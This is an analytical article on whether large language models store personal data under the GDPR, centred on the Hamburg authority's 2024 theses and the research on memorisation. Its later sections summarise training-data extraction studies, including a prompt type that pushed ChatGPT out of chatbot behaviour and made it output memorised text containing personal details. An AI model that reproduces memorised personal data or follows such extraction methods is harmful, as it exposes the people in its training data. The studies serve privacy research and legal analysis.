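# The Hamburg data protection authority on whether large language models store personal data

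## What did the Hamburg authority claim, and what would follow from it?

In July 2024 the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that large language models do not store personal data within the meaning of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The authority no longer relies on that claim. In its annual report for 2025, the *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), it wrote that a European opinion of December 2024 had replaced the paper's theses. The legal scholar Pesch (2025), citing two independent sources, reports that the authority expressly gave up the view before a Cologne court.

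A large language model, the part of a chatbot such as ChatGPT that produces the words, is a network trained on very large amounts of text, much of it about real people. If the trained model contains personal data, everyone who keeps a copy is handling that data and has legal duties to the people it concerns. Otherwise, keeping a copy is no different, for data protection purposes, from keeping any other piece of software.

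### The authority and the weight of its paper

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI) supervises companies and public bodies in the state of Hamburg. Germany also has a federal commissioner, but state authorities oversee most private businesses. Thomas Fuchs has headed the Hamburg office since 2021. In 2024, the office received more than 2,600 complaints and concluded 20 fine proceedings totalling over €1.2 million, according to its *33. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2025). It received more than 4,200 complaints in 2025.

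Under Chapter VI of the GDPR, a data protection authority does not take instructions from anyone. It can demand information, carry out audits and enter premises. It can also reprimand an organisation, order it to correct or erase data, ban processing and impose fines.

The Hamburg authority has less power over multinationals. A company active in several EU countries answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main establishment, and for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that has been Ireland since May 2018. Within Germany, section 19(2) of the Federal Data Protection Act makes Hamburg, where Meta has its German office, responsible for Facebook. This role proved limited in spring 2025, when Meta announced that it would train AI on adult users' public posts. According to HmbBfDI, the authority prepared an urgency procedure against the company but dropped it after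 the Irish authority accepted Meta's legal basis and the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused to stop the training.

The Hamburg discussion paper uses none of the authority's coercive powers. The GDPR also allows an authority to address opinions to the public on any data protection question, and the paper is best understood as an exercise of that advisory role. It does not order anyone to do anything, and it does not bind courts or other regulators. A company in Hamburg could reasonably take it as a sign of how its regulator would treat it, but companies in Munich or Dublin could not, because they have different regulators.

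In the German version, *Large Language Models und personenbezogene Daten*, the authority calls the text a "Debattenimpuls", a prompt for debate. In a September 2024 editorial, *Hamburger Thesen zum Personenbezug von Large Language Models*, Fuchs wrote that data protection authorities had so far taken hardly any firm positions on language models. He thought it was not enough to publish supposedly final positions after years of examination, and he accepted the risk that someone would refute the authority's theses.

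### What the law protects

Chapter I of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". The information need not include a name. HmbBfDI gives the example of a library card that shows only digits. The number is personal data for anyone who can look up the holder in the library's database. Processing means any operation on such data, and the legal definition expressly includes storage, so an organisation that keeps data without ever looking at them is processing them. The controller is whoever decides why and how the data are processed. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a hosting company does for its customers.

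A controller needs a legal basis, for example the consent of the people concerned or a legitimate interest of its own that their interests do not override. It must also respond when they exercise their rights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's authorities agree common positions, lists eight such rights in its guide *Respect individuals’ rights*. Three matter most for language models. The right of access (Article 15) entitles people to learn what data an organisation holds about them and to obtain a copy. The right to rectification (Article 16) entitles them to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The right to erasure (Article 17) applies only in certain cases, such as when the organisation processed the data unlawfully. All three rights apply only if somebody is processing personal data.

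### How a language model produces text

Before a model processes text, a program splits the text into tokens, fragments that are usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word. In HmbBfDI's example, the German sentence "Ist ein LLM personenbezogen?" (loosely, "Does an LLM store personal data?") becomes twelve tokens. Each token has a number, such as 40 for "I" and 301 for "st". A vocabulary of several tens of thousands of tokens is enough for all the model's input and output. Inside the model, each token corresponds to an embedding, a long list of numbers (such as −0.74, 0.42, −0.53) that places the token in relation to all the others.

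During training, the network receives a stretch of text and calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The training software compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and slightly adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to make that token more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developer has a file of parameters. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 have 8 billion and 70 billion of them. The file does not contain the training texts as documents. HmbBfDI tends to use "embeddings" for everything the model has learned about how tokens relate, but embeddings are only one part of the parameters, and much of what the model learns is in the other parts.

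To generate text, the model runs the same calculation as in training but doesn't adjust its parameters. It turns the user's prompt into tokens, computes the probabilities for the next token, selects one, adds it to the end and starts again. HmbBfDI illustrates this with the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). The model assembles the name from "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". After "gel", the token "ogen" completes "gelogen" ("lied"), whereas "b" would make "gelb" ("yellow"). According to the authority, the model contains no entry for Mia Müller, only numbers that make "ller" a likely successor to "Mü" in some contexts. HmbBfDI concluded from this that, legally, the model holds no information about her.

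People use language models as part of a larger system, however. In Fuchs's example, ChatGPT is the system and GPT-4o is the model inside it. The system also includes a user interface, filters for inputs and outputs, and often a database or web search whose results it adds to the prompt. The authority later compared the model to an engine and the system to the vehicle. The distinction matters because the authority's claim was only about the model. Everyone would agree that a customer database connected to a chatbot contains personal data, and so does a prompt with a name in it.

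### The three theses

The Hamburg authority's first thesis is that the "mere storage" of a language model is not processing, because the model stores no personal data. The authority adds that the surrounding system must comply with the GDPR where it processes personal data, particularly in its output.

The second thesis is that people therefore cannot direct their rights at the model. They can demand access, rectification or erasure for a system's input and output from the responsible provider or deployer. In the English version, such claims can "certainly" relate to input and output, but the German original has "zumindest" ("at least"), which leaves room for claims about other parts of the system, such as a database.

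The third claim concerns models trained unlawfully on personal data. Developers who train on personal data must obey the GDPR and respect people's rights, but violations at that stage "do not affect the lawfulness of using such a model within an AI system". Of the three claims, this one probably mattered most to business, since few companies that use a language model can find out what data it was trained on.

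Fuchs denied that any of this weakened data protection. He wrote that the aim was to strengthen it where it could work best, in the training of models and in their output. The theses do leave duties in place at those two stages, but they remove any duty attached to the trained model stored on a server.

### Five cases

The HmbBfDI works through five situations to show what its claim would mean in practice. In each, the legal position would be different if the model did contain personal data.

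Suppose a company or public body deploys a model from an outside supplier, and it later emerges that the supplier had no legal basis for using personal data in training. Under the theses, only the supplier is responsible for the violation, both to the people in the training data and to the regulator. The deployer may keep using the model and has duties only for its own system. If the model contained those people's data, the deployer would also be processing that data and would need its own legal basis. In its report for 2025, HmbBfDI says the EDPB now expects a deployer in this position to weigh the interests at stake, taking its own safeguards into account, and to check and document where the model came from, including whether a court or authority has found its training unlawful. The authority adds that deployers of large language models can hardly prove they have examined a model's lawfulness,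 because the training data mostly come from the open internet.

If a person types their own name into an organisation's chatbot and gets false information back, the organisation that runs the chatbot owes them access to the data in the input and output, correction of what is wrong and, where the conditions are met, erasure. These rights do not extend to the model itself, and HmbBfDI even states that the GDPR's principle of accuracy does not apply to it. But correcting one answer does not stop the model from producing the same falsehood for the next user, so the remedy has to come from the system around it. LLMoin, the chatbot of Hamburg's own administration, sorts requests by their purpose and checks them against a denylist. HmbBfDI says this allows the operators to give effect to objections, corrections and erasures without changing the model.

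If the model held the false statement as personal data, the person could demand that the developer, and arguably anyone else who keeps a copy of the model, correct or delete it there. They might be unable to comply, because according to the authority's own paper, the parameters can't be adjusted selectively without putting the whole model's functioning at risk. Germany's federal data protection commissioner included the question of how to guarantee access, rectification and erasure for language models in a 2025 consultation (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026, *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*).

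Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own data, for instance so that it can answer a firm's customer letters. Whoever does this takes on the developer's role. HmbBfDI recommends using as little personal data as possible and preferring synthetic data (artificially generated examples) where it serves the purpose. If the organisation does use personal data, it needs a legal basis and must be able to honour the rights of its customers or employees. In the authority's view, these duties apply to the training and the collected data, but not to the new weights. If they did apply to the weights, the weights would be a second store of the same records. A customer's valid erasure request would then apply to them too, perhaps forcing the firm to retrain, and passing the model to another company would count as disclosing data. The theses are hardest to defend here, because the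 authority itself accepts that fine-tuned models occasionally reproduce training data.

The claim applies most clearly to a locally run model. Suppose an organisation downloads a model to its own server and builds an internal knowledge tool on it. Storing the model, HmbBfDI writes, "is not relevant under data protection law". The organisation still owes its employees, and anyone who appears in their questions or in the answers, the usual rights over input and output. If the model did store personal data, the organisation's duties would begin with the download, before anyone used the tool. It would become a controller for data it had never seen and could not list, and would have to find a legal basis, ensure security and, unless an exemption applied, inform the people concerned.

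An organisation that uses a model through an application programming interface (API), an online connection to a provider's servers, does not hold the model itself. In the paper's example, employees use such a model to summarise texts. Their employer must again ensure that people can exercise their rights over the input and output. Before the service starts, it must also settle who is responsible for what, including whether the provider is its processor, a joint controller or an independent controller. If the model contained personal data, the provider would be responsible for the storage in the first instance. The employer would still be affected, because each query could count as a use of that data, which would make the division of responsibility harder to settle.

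In both of these last cases the authority adds advice that fits oddly with its main claim. It says organisations should guard against extraction, meaning attempts to obtain training data through a model's answers. Those who run a model locally should apply the developer's safeguards and add their own filters, and those who rent one should choose a provider with protections in place. In a footnote, the authority repeats its doubt whether any records extracted this way would be personal data. The advice is defensible on the authority's own terms, because a name and address on a user's screen are personal data there, whatever the legal status of the parameters that produced them. By giving it, the authority also concedes that something worth protecting can come out of a model. This advice has held up better than the paper's theses. When HmbBfDI completed its examination of LLMoin in October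 2025, applying the EDPB's opinion, it again asked whether filters and standing instructions to the model sufficiently limited the risk of extraction, and found that they did for an internal tool with a restricted group of users.

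## Does the legal argument hold?

The Hamburg discussion paper makes two independent legal arguments. The first is that the contents of a language model do not "relate" to any person, so they do not meet the first requirement of the GDPR's definition of personal data. The definition also requires that the person be identified or identifiable. The authority's second argument is that even if someone can extract training data from a model, the attempt takes so much effort, or is so legally doubtful, that the people in the data do not count as identifiable.

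If the first argument is right, no language model contains personal data, whoever holds the model and whatever tools become available. HmbBfDI draws this conclusion itself when it writes that the answer does not depend on the means a controller might have. The second argument can show only that particular people cannot currently access the data in a particular model, because the effort required changes with technology. The general claim that language models store no personal data therefore depends on the first argument alone.

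### Tokens and identifiers

The authority bases its first argument on decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of the GDPR binds national courts and regulators. *Breyer* (2016) concerned dynamic IP addresses, the temporary numbers assigned to people's devices when they connect to the internet. *Nowak* (2017) concerned a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them. A 2023 case dealt with vehicle identification numbers, and *IAB Europe* (2024) with the "TC string", a code the online advertising industry uses to record what a user has consented to. According to HmbBfDI, each of these items stands in for the identity, characteristics or circumstances of a particular person, or for an object belonging to that person, and its function is "a targeted association".

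HmbBfDI argues that tokens such as "Mü" and "ller" have no such function, and that the learned relationships between them reflect patterns of German, not information about a woman called Mia Müller. The authority is right about these fragments. But the example favours its argument, because Müller is such a common surname that a model would learn to complete it even if the training data never mentioned a Mia. The Swiss lawyer David Vasella chose a harder case on his blog, datenrecht.ch. When he asked ChatGPT who Switzerland's federal data protection commissioner was, it named Adrian Lobsiger and said he had held the office since 2016. The association between the man and the office is a fact about him, even though the system composed the sentence afresh, as HmbBfDI would point out. Vasella thought it could hardly matter whether a model stores such a statement as plain text or in some very indirect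 form, so long as it can produce it.

The Court's test is also wider than "targeted association". Since *Nowak*, information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025), the CJEU pointed to the word "or", which means that examining the content can be enough. An exam answer is not a placeholder for anybody, but it relates to the candidate because, as the CJEU's press release on *Nowak* put it, it reflects the candidate's knowledge and competence in a field. HmbBfDI explains that case by purpose, since an exam exists to assess a specific person. That is correct, but purpose is only one of three alternatives. The statement that Mia Müller has lied relates to her by its content, whatever its purpose.

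In *EDPS v SRB* the CJEU described the data in *Breyer* and *IAB Europe* as "inherently impersonal". On the Court's account, they were nevertheless personal data because the controller had legal means of getting the missing identifying information from someone else. This creates a further difficulty for HmbBfDI, which relies on the same decisions to show that the question of means never arises for a language model. The authority could reply that an IP address at least belongs to one connection at a time, whereas the token "ller" belongs to nobody. That is true, but it does not settle whether the token is the right thing to examine.

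Judging each fragment separately would imply that ordinary files contain no personal data either. "Mia Müller hat gelogen." becomes eight tokens, which someone could save as eight numbers in a file. The file would contain a statement about Mia Müller, even though none of the numbers relates to her on its own. The same is true of the letters on a page or the bits on a disk. In *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), David Rosenthal, a lawyer at the Swiss firm Vischer, gives the example of a CV scanned and saved as a JPEG. Nobody could recognise a person in the file's numbers until a program turned them back into a picture. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) make the same point about MP3 and PDF files in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, and conclude that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR.

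To save its argument, the authority would have to show that training also destroys the associations between the fragments. It asserts that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations and loses "concrete characteristics and references to specific individuals". But this factual claim is wrong for at least some people. Rosenthal queried GPT-4o directly rather than through ChatGPT, and it gave Donald Trump's date of birth as 14 June 1946 even when he varied the wording and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. He reasons that the date must have come from the model because it was not in the prompt.

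Nolte and colleagues altered such an association in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model originally completed a sentence about the last name of the US president with "Trump". They used an existing editing technique to change the parameters so that it answered "Macron", while its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. The edit was only partly successful, because a differently worded question about the president still produced "Trump". The experiment also covered only one fact about one very famous man, so it doesn't show how many people a model holds information about. Still, the result is difficult to reconcile with the view that the parameters contain only patterns of language.

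HmbBfDI also cites the Danish data protection authority, which in 2023 likened a model to a statistical report. A report that contains only aggregate results is not personal data, even if the statistician worked from personal files. The comparison suits much of what a model learns, such as grammar. Nolte and colleagues reply that nobody can query a statistical report with a person's name and receive information about that person.

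### Encryption and compression

HmbBfDI anticipates one version of this objection in a footnote. Encrypted personal data look like gibberish but are still personal data for anyone who can decrypt them, so the same might be true of the numbers in a model. It argues that encryption is different because it maps each plaintext to exactly one ciphertext and back again, so the right key restores the original in full. A language model has no such key, and its developer cannot turn the parameters back into the training texts because most of the detail has been lost.

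This is a good answer to the encryption comparison, and Vasella, who raised that comparison, accepts that a model has no recoverable one-to-one relationship between content and output. But it only shows that a model is not a ciphertext. Lossy compression, the method behind JPEG and MP3, also has no key that restores the original, because it permanently discards detail that the viewer or listener is unlikely to miss. A compressed passport photo is still a picture of its owner. Under the GDPR, what matters is whether information about a person is present, regardless of whether someone could rebuild the source it came from.

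Nor does the information have to be exact. As Nolte and colleagues point out, a blurred image or a partly incorrect detail can be enough to identify someone. (They also compare training to a ZIP file, which is less apt, since unzipping a file restores every bit of it.)

The comparison with compression also has limits, and they help the authority. A JPEG program keeps a recognisable version of a whole picture, while training processes an enormous collection of text and keeps mostly what appears often or is very distinctive. Rosenthal calls the result "very, very 'lossy'" and thinks it just as wrong to say that a model contains all the personal data it was trained on as to say that it contains none. A model might contain some detail about a head of government's career but nothing about a person whose name appeared once in a forum. On this view, one has to ask separately for each person and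 each piece of information whether the model contains it.

It also matters whether the model contains the information or makes it up. HmbBfDI rightly says that a plausible personal detail in an answer does not prove that the model memorised it. Rosenthal gives the example of a program that combines random names with random birthdays. It will sometimes produce a real person's name and birthday, but it doesn't contain that person's data. He suggests varying the question and checking whether the answer stays the same. When he asked GPT-4o for the birthday of the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, it always gave October 1987, but the day varied between the 3rd, the 9th and the 14th as he changed the temperature. For "Maximilian Schrems", it gave the 11th with fairly high probability. Rosenthal concludes that the model contained the month and year, and that the day was a guess for the short name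 but not for the long one. The test is rough, since a model may also be consistently wrong for reasons unrelated to the person, but anyone can run it without access to the training data.

### Effort and prohibited means

If the first argument fails, a model may still be anonymous because nobody can realistically extract the personal data it holds. Under Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the test covers all the means that the controller "or another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, taking into account cost, time, available technology and technological developments. According to the passage of *Breyer* reproduced in SCL's *Breyer*, a commentary from the Society for Computers and Law, a means does not count if the law prohibits the identification or if it is practically impossible because of a disproportionate effort in time, cost and manpower, so that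 the risk appears "in reality to be insignificant".

HmbBfDI applies both parts of the test to attacks on language models. It says an effective attack takes expertise and time that the average user lacks. To know whether an answer is real training data or an invention, the attacker must compare it with the training texts, which developers rarely publish. The authority also says that only researchers currently make this effort, and that developers respond by improving their defences. It does not rule out that deliberately getting past those defences is an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code, which punishes people who gain unauthorised access to specially secured data by overcoming the protection.

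Much personal information also comes out of a model without an attack. Rosenthal obtained Trump's birthday with an ordinary question. Pesch writes in her 2025 submission to the federal data protection commissioner, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, that chatbot users can extract training data with prompts as simple as "Who is…". Such a question takes almost no effort and bypasses no protection, so neither limb of *Breyer* applies to it. The authority's argument can therefore apply only to information that cannot be extracted without a targeted attack.

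The need to check a model's answers against its training data does little to prevent identification. The developer has those data and is usually a controller, so its means of identifying people are the first to consider. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its customer letters likewise has the letters. An outsider has neither the training data nor the letters, but if the model gives them a named person's correct address, they can identify that person without knowing which document it came from.

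Models with published weights are even harder to reconcile with the authority's argument. Anyone who downloads one can query it without limit and without the input and output filters on the provider's servers. This person does not seem to overcome any protection in the sense of section 202a by querying a file that the developer released for general use, unless a court were to treat the refusals trained into the model as such protection. The developer also cannot recall the file, so an extraction method discovered three years from now will work on today's copies, and Recital 26 expressly includes technological developments in the test. National criminal law is relevant to the test, since *Breyer* turned on the legal channels open to a website operator in Germany, but "another person" may well live in a different country.

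The authority's remark that only researchers mount such attacks also supports the opposite conclusion, because researchers count as "another person" too, as does an intelligence service or a data broker with a large budget. Pesch argues that for publicly available general-purpose models the identification of some people is highly likely or even certain, because researchers keep trying to extract personal data and keep succeeding. She therefore classifies pre-trained language models as personal data. She and Böhme set out this position in the journal *MMR* in 2023, before the Hamburg paper appeared, and she names a 2024 article by Engeler and Rolfes in the journal *ZD* as taking the same view. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, follows Pesch and Böhme on public models and treats storing a model as processing unless its developer has anonymised the data in it, for instance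 with techniques that limit what a model can retain about any individual during training.

Pesch accepts that a model from which someone has extracted personal data could still count as anonymous if identification remained unlikely. Legally, data is either anonymous or personal, but in technical terms anonymity is a matter of degree, so the classification depends on whether identification is reasonably likely. She also thinks a transcription feature in a messaging app is far less likely to output personal training data than a public model that researchers are deliberately probing. She objects to general assurances that extraction is difficult, and says the GDPR requires providers and deployers to substantiate the risks with their own research.

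### Whose means count after EDPS v SRB

The Court decided *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025, more than a year after the Hamburg paper. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each marked with a random code instead of a name. Only the SRB could connect the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the participants about Deloitte. The case fell under the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, but the CJEU reads that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

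The Court rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data of this sort are personal data for everyone as long as the key exists somewhere. It said the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if Deloitte could not lift the protective measures and those measures really prevented it from identifying the people who wrote them, including by cross-checking with other information. Whose perspective counts depends on the circumstances of the processing. For the duty to inform people when collecting their data, the controller's perspective counts, so the SRB lost this part of the case. The Court added that if a controller makes impersonal data available to others who have the means to identify someone, the data can become personal for those recipients and, indirectly, for the controller.

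The judgment does not mention language models, and the analogy is imperfect because Deloitte lacked a list that only the SRB had, whereas a model may produce the name and the fact together. With that reservation, the judgment helps organisations that use a model more than it helps the Hamburg theses. The same file can contain personal data for one holder and none for another, so there can be no general rule that models do or do not store personal data.

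A firm can fairly claim to be in Deloitte's position if its employees reach a rented model only through a summarising tool and cannot remove its restrictions. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own server can switch off the filters, yet HmbBfDI declared storage irrelevant to data protection for this arrangement. A developer that publishes its weights must consider the means available to everyone who might download them.

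Rosenthal had reached a similar position in July 2024, working from *Breyer* and the case on vehicle numbers. In his view, whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output. He compares the model to a vault and the prompt to its key, so that anyone with no key, or no reason to use it, holds no personal data. A company that uses a model only to polish its own texts need not worry about what the model could output about Donald Trump, but the provider of a public chatbot must expect users to ask about him. He believes most business uses resemble the first case.

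The contestable part of Rosenthal's argument is that the holder must have a reason to use the key. He takes this from Swiss case law, which considers whether a holder has an interest in identifying someone as well as the ability to do so, and he argues that the EU's word "reasonably" amounts to much the same. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court referred to legal prohibition and practical impossibility, and asked whether Deloitte was in a position to lift the safeguards. An employee who could type a colleague's name into an unrestricted chatbot, but has not yet wanted to, does not easily fit that test. Rosenthal also suggests that chatbot providers need not expect questions about private individuals until they receive some. That seems too generous, because one of HmbBfDI's own examples is a person typing their own name into a chatbot.

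### What the defenders say

Markus Wünschelbaum, who advises the Hamburg authority on policy and data strategy, defended the paper on a podcast in September 2024. According to the show notes of PrivacyPod's *Large Language Models do not store personal data* (2024), his technical case was "all about probabilities", and the episode also covered what would follow if models did store personal data and whether that would make sense.

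The appeal to probabilities is the weaker of the two points. Rosenthal counters it with the example of an employer that logs activity by IP address. Someone else may occasionally use an employee's computer, so the log shows only who was probably at the keyboard, but everyone still regards the log as the employee's personal data.

The consequences are a more serious matter. Rosenthal notes that if every copy of a model were personal data for everyone, many people would be controllers without knowing that they had a model on their computer. Nolte and colleagues accept such consequences. They think researchers need a legal basis even to upload a model to a sharing platform such as Hugging Face or to download one from it, and that practical difficulty is no reason to read the GDPR more narrowly. Vasella suspected that the fear of an effective ban on language models had inspired the Hamburg theses,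 and he would look for a solution in exceptions to the law's requirements. *EDPS v SRB* offers some relief without new legislation, though an organisation has to show that its own facts qualify. The CJEU held there that the concept of personal data "is not unlimited", and that duties that presuppose identification cannot be imposed on an entity that is in no position to identify anyone.

The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) defends much of Hamburg's reasoning in its reply to the federal commissioner's consultation. It argues that models are not databases because storing data means keeping them retrievable in their original format. The GDPR contains no such condition. Bitkom also compares a model to a calculator, which applies internal rules to an input without processing anyone's data. But a model's parameters, unlike a calculator's rules, depend on the data used to train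 it. Bitkom rates the risk of extraction as very low under realistic conditions, but it defines extraction as malicious exfiltration, which excludes cases where a model outputs personal data in response to an ordinary question.

Still, Bitkom does not adopt the general claim. It agrees that each model needs an individual assessment and grants that answers about well-known people may match public information about them. It proposes to call a model anonymous if its developer did not design it to reproduce personal data, if nobody can identify people by reasonable means, and if the model's answers contain no stable personal content. GPT-4o would fail the last condition because it always gives the same date for Donald Trump's birthday.

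## What does the evidence on memorisation show?

GPT-4o's consistent answer about Donald Trump's birthday is weak evidence about less famous people. HmbBfDI based its legal argument on three general factual claims: that training leaves only general patterns, that models reproduce training data mainly after fine-tuning and under targeted attack, and that such attacks cost too much for anyone but researchers. The first two claims are not true in general, and the third is partly right.

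### How fragments add up to a fact

The authority's Mia Müller example relies on each token being meaningless by itself, but the same is true of each digit in a phone number. Suppose that, after the words "Mia Müller's number is", a model gives the correct first digit a probability of 0.99, and does the same for each later digit when the preceding ones are correct. If every digit is one token, the model produces the whole ten-digit number with a probability of 0.99^10, or about 90%. A random guess would have a one in ten billion chance of being right. The model therefore contains information about her number, although no single parameter holds it.

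Much lower probabilities can also matter, because a user can ask again. If a model produces a certain string 1% of the time, the string has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent attempts. But the other answers may be wrong numbers that look just as convincing, so repetition mainly helps someone who can recognise the right one.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use the same arithmetic to measure memorisation. They give a model 50 tokens from a book and multiply the probabilities it assigns to each of the next 50. If each of those probabilities were 90%, the model would produce the exact passage only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers count a passage as extracted if its overall probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model almost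 never assigns a passage that high a probability unless it has memorised the text. A version of Meta's first Llama model assigned one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* an overall probability of 35%.

The embeddings, in which HmbBfDI places a model's learned "knowledge", could not hold such a passage on their own, because a token's embedding is the same in every sentence. To make "ller" likely after one name and unlikely after another, the model needs its other parameters, which combine the tokens of a text and process the result. Nobody fully understands how the layers divide this work, but it is much less controversial that memorised text is somewhere in the parameters. Cooper and colleagues quote an earlier paper's statement that "there is nowhere else it could be".

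The parameters also have enough capacity to store specific details. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models, some on random data, which contain no patterns to learn. They estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A phone number of ten random digits contains about 33 bits, so storing it would take nine or ten parameters' worth of capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits per parameter from earlier research, including work on invented facts.

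The same experiments give some support to HmbBfDI's position. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they reach capacity and then, as the training data grow further, begin to generalise and memorise less. A model trained on far more text than it can store must reduce most of it to patterns. This explains why models lose most specific details, but not why they would lose all of them.

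### What researchers had extracted before the Hamburg paper

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied GPT-2, an OpenAI model without task-specific fine-tuning. They generated 600,000 samples, ranked them by signs of memorisation and picked 1,800 to inspect. Web searches and a check by OpenAI against the original data confirmed that 604 contained memorised text. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news reports and 32 included contact details of people or companies. One gave a person's full name, address, e-mail address and phone number. Because the researchers picked the samples most likely to contain memorised text, the result does not show how often GPT-2 reproduces such text in normal use. They also found a memorised passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published, with no attack involved.

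In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted nine open models with short, random snippets of Wikipedia. Depending on the model, 0.16% to 1.4% of the generated tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data.

ChatGPT at first seemed much safer, with a rate of 0.02%. The researchers then found a type of prompt that made it stop responding like a chatbot, and the rate rose about 150-fold. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found memorised personal details in 16.9% of them.

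The researchers gave the beginnings of 1,000 memorised passages to a sister model of ChatGPT that had probably had different fine-tuning, and it completed 75% of them correctly. They concluded that both models had memorised the passages in pre-training, the first and much longer phase of training, on general text, and that fine-tuning had made the passages harder to extract without removing them. If so, the extraction from ChatGPT doesn't fit HmbBfDI's account, even though ChatGPT is a fine-tuned model. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks, covers extraction from both pre-trained and fine-tuned models.

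The $200 understates the effort because it covers only the queries. To check which outputs were memorised, Nasr and colleagues assembled nine terabytes of web text and ran a machine with 176 processor cores for three weeks, though this served all the experiments in their paper. HmbBfDI is right that this kind of verification is laborious, but someone who wants one person's phone number can check it by dialling. In a sample of 494 outputs, manual web searches identified 150 as memorised, while automatic comparison with the nine terabytes identified 70.

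This case also fits the authority's remark that developers respond to attacks. The method worked only on that ChatGPT model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to act before they published.

### Experiments on personal data

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public. They checked by hand 483 e-mail addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from those data, then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, including almost 20% of the e-mail addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. Even a model with 160 million parameters reproduced 2.7% of the items. The test shows what a model has retained, but under favourable conditions, since an outsider would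 rarely have the original text to use as a prompt.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage in some of its experiments. The study used seven open models whose training data included the published e-mails of the energy company Enron. Given generic prompts that contained no text from any real e-mail, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J produced an average of 374 different genuine addresses in 5,000 attempts. All the experiments together recovered 1,843 addresses and 1,091 phone numbers and took 45.5 hours of graphics-processor time. None of the models had been fine-tuned on the e-mails, so the result counts against HmbBfDI's claims about fine-tuning and about the effort extraction takes. It is less clear evidence against the claim about targeted attacks, since sending 5,000 automated prompts is hardly ordinary use.

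Details that occur often in the training data are much easier to recover. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once, but 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. A person whose address appears once on an obscure page therefore runs a much smaller risk than one whose e-mail signature appears in thousands of messages.

All of these models are small by current standards. Researchers choose them because their training data can be inspected, unlike those of the leading commercial models. Both studies found that larger models reproduce more of their training data, but nobody outside the companies can say how much personal data their newest models contain.

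### Memorised, guessed or invented

Experiments support HmbBfDI's warning that a plausible detail may be invented. When Makhlouf and colleagues prompted one model with sentences designed to elicit an e-mail address, it wrote an average of 1,632 different addresses per run, of which only 27 matched the Enron data. Others may have come from elsewhere in the training data, but the researchers think a model can invent many plausible addresses. The proportion of real details varies with the method, and in the ChatGPT experiment, 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details did contain them.

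A model can also work out a detail from its prompt. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. Given the preceding text, the largest correctly completed 1.08% of the e-mail addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In the successful e-mail cases, the prompt already revealed an average of 90% of the address by the researchers' measure, for instance through the owner's name. Some prompts for phone numbers contained a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. Once the researchers excluded prompts with such clues, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

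Luo and colleagues' result is the best recent evidence for the authority's side, and it weakens some of the results above. A model that has learned how Enron formed its e-mail addresses can combine a common first name and surname and produce a real employee's address. A company's phone numbers often share their first digits, which also makes correct guesses more likely. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge this problem for e-mail addresses but reply that a real person's contact details are exposed either way. The output does expose them, but a model that guessed an address from a pattern did not contain that address. Pattern-guessing does not easily explain why models output addresses that occur 50 times in the training data so much more often than those that occur once. Luo and colleagues also tested only contact details, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so their result does not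 extend to a politician's career or a widely reported accusation.

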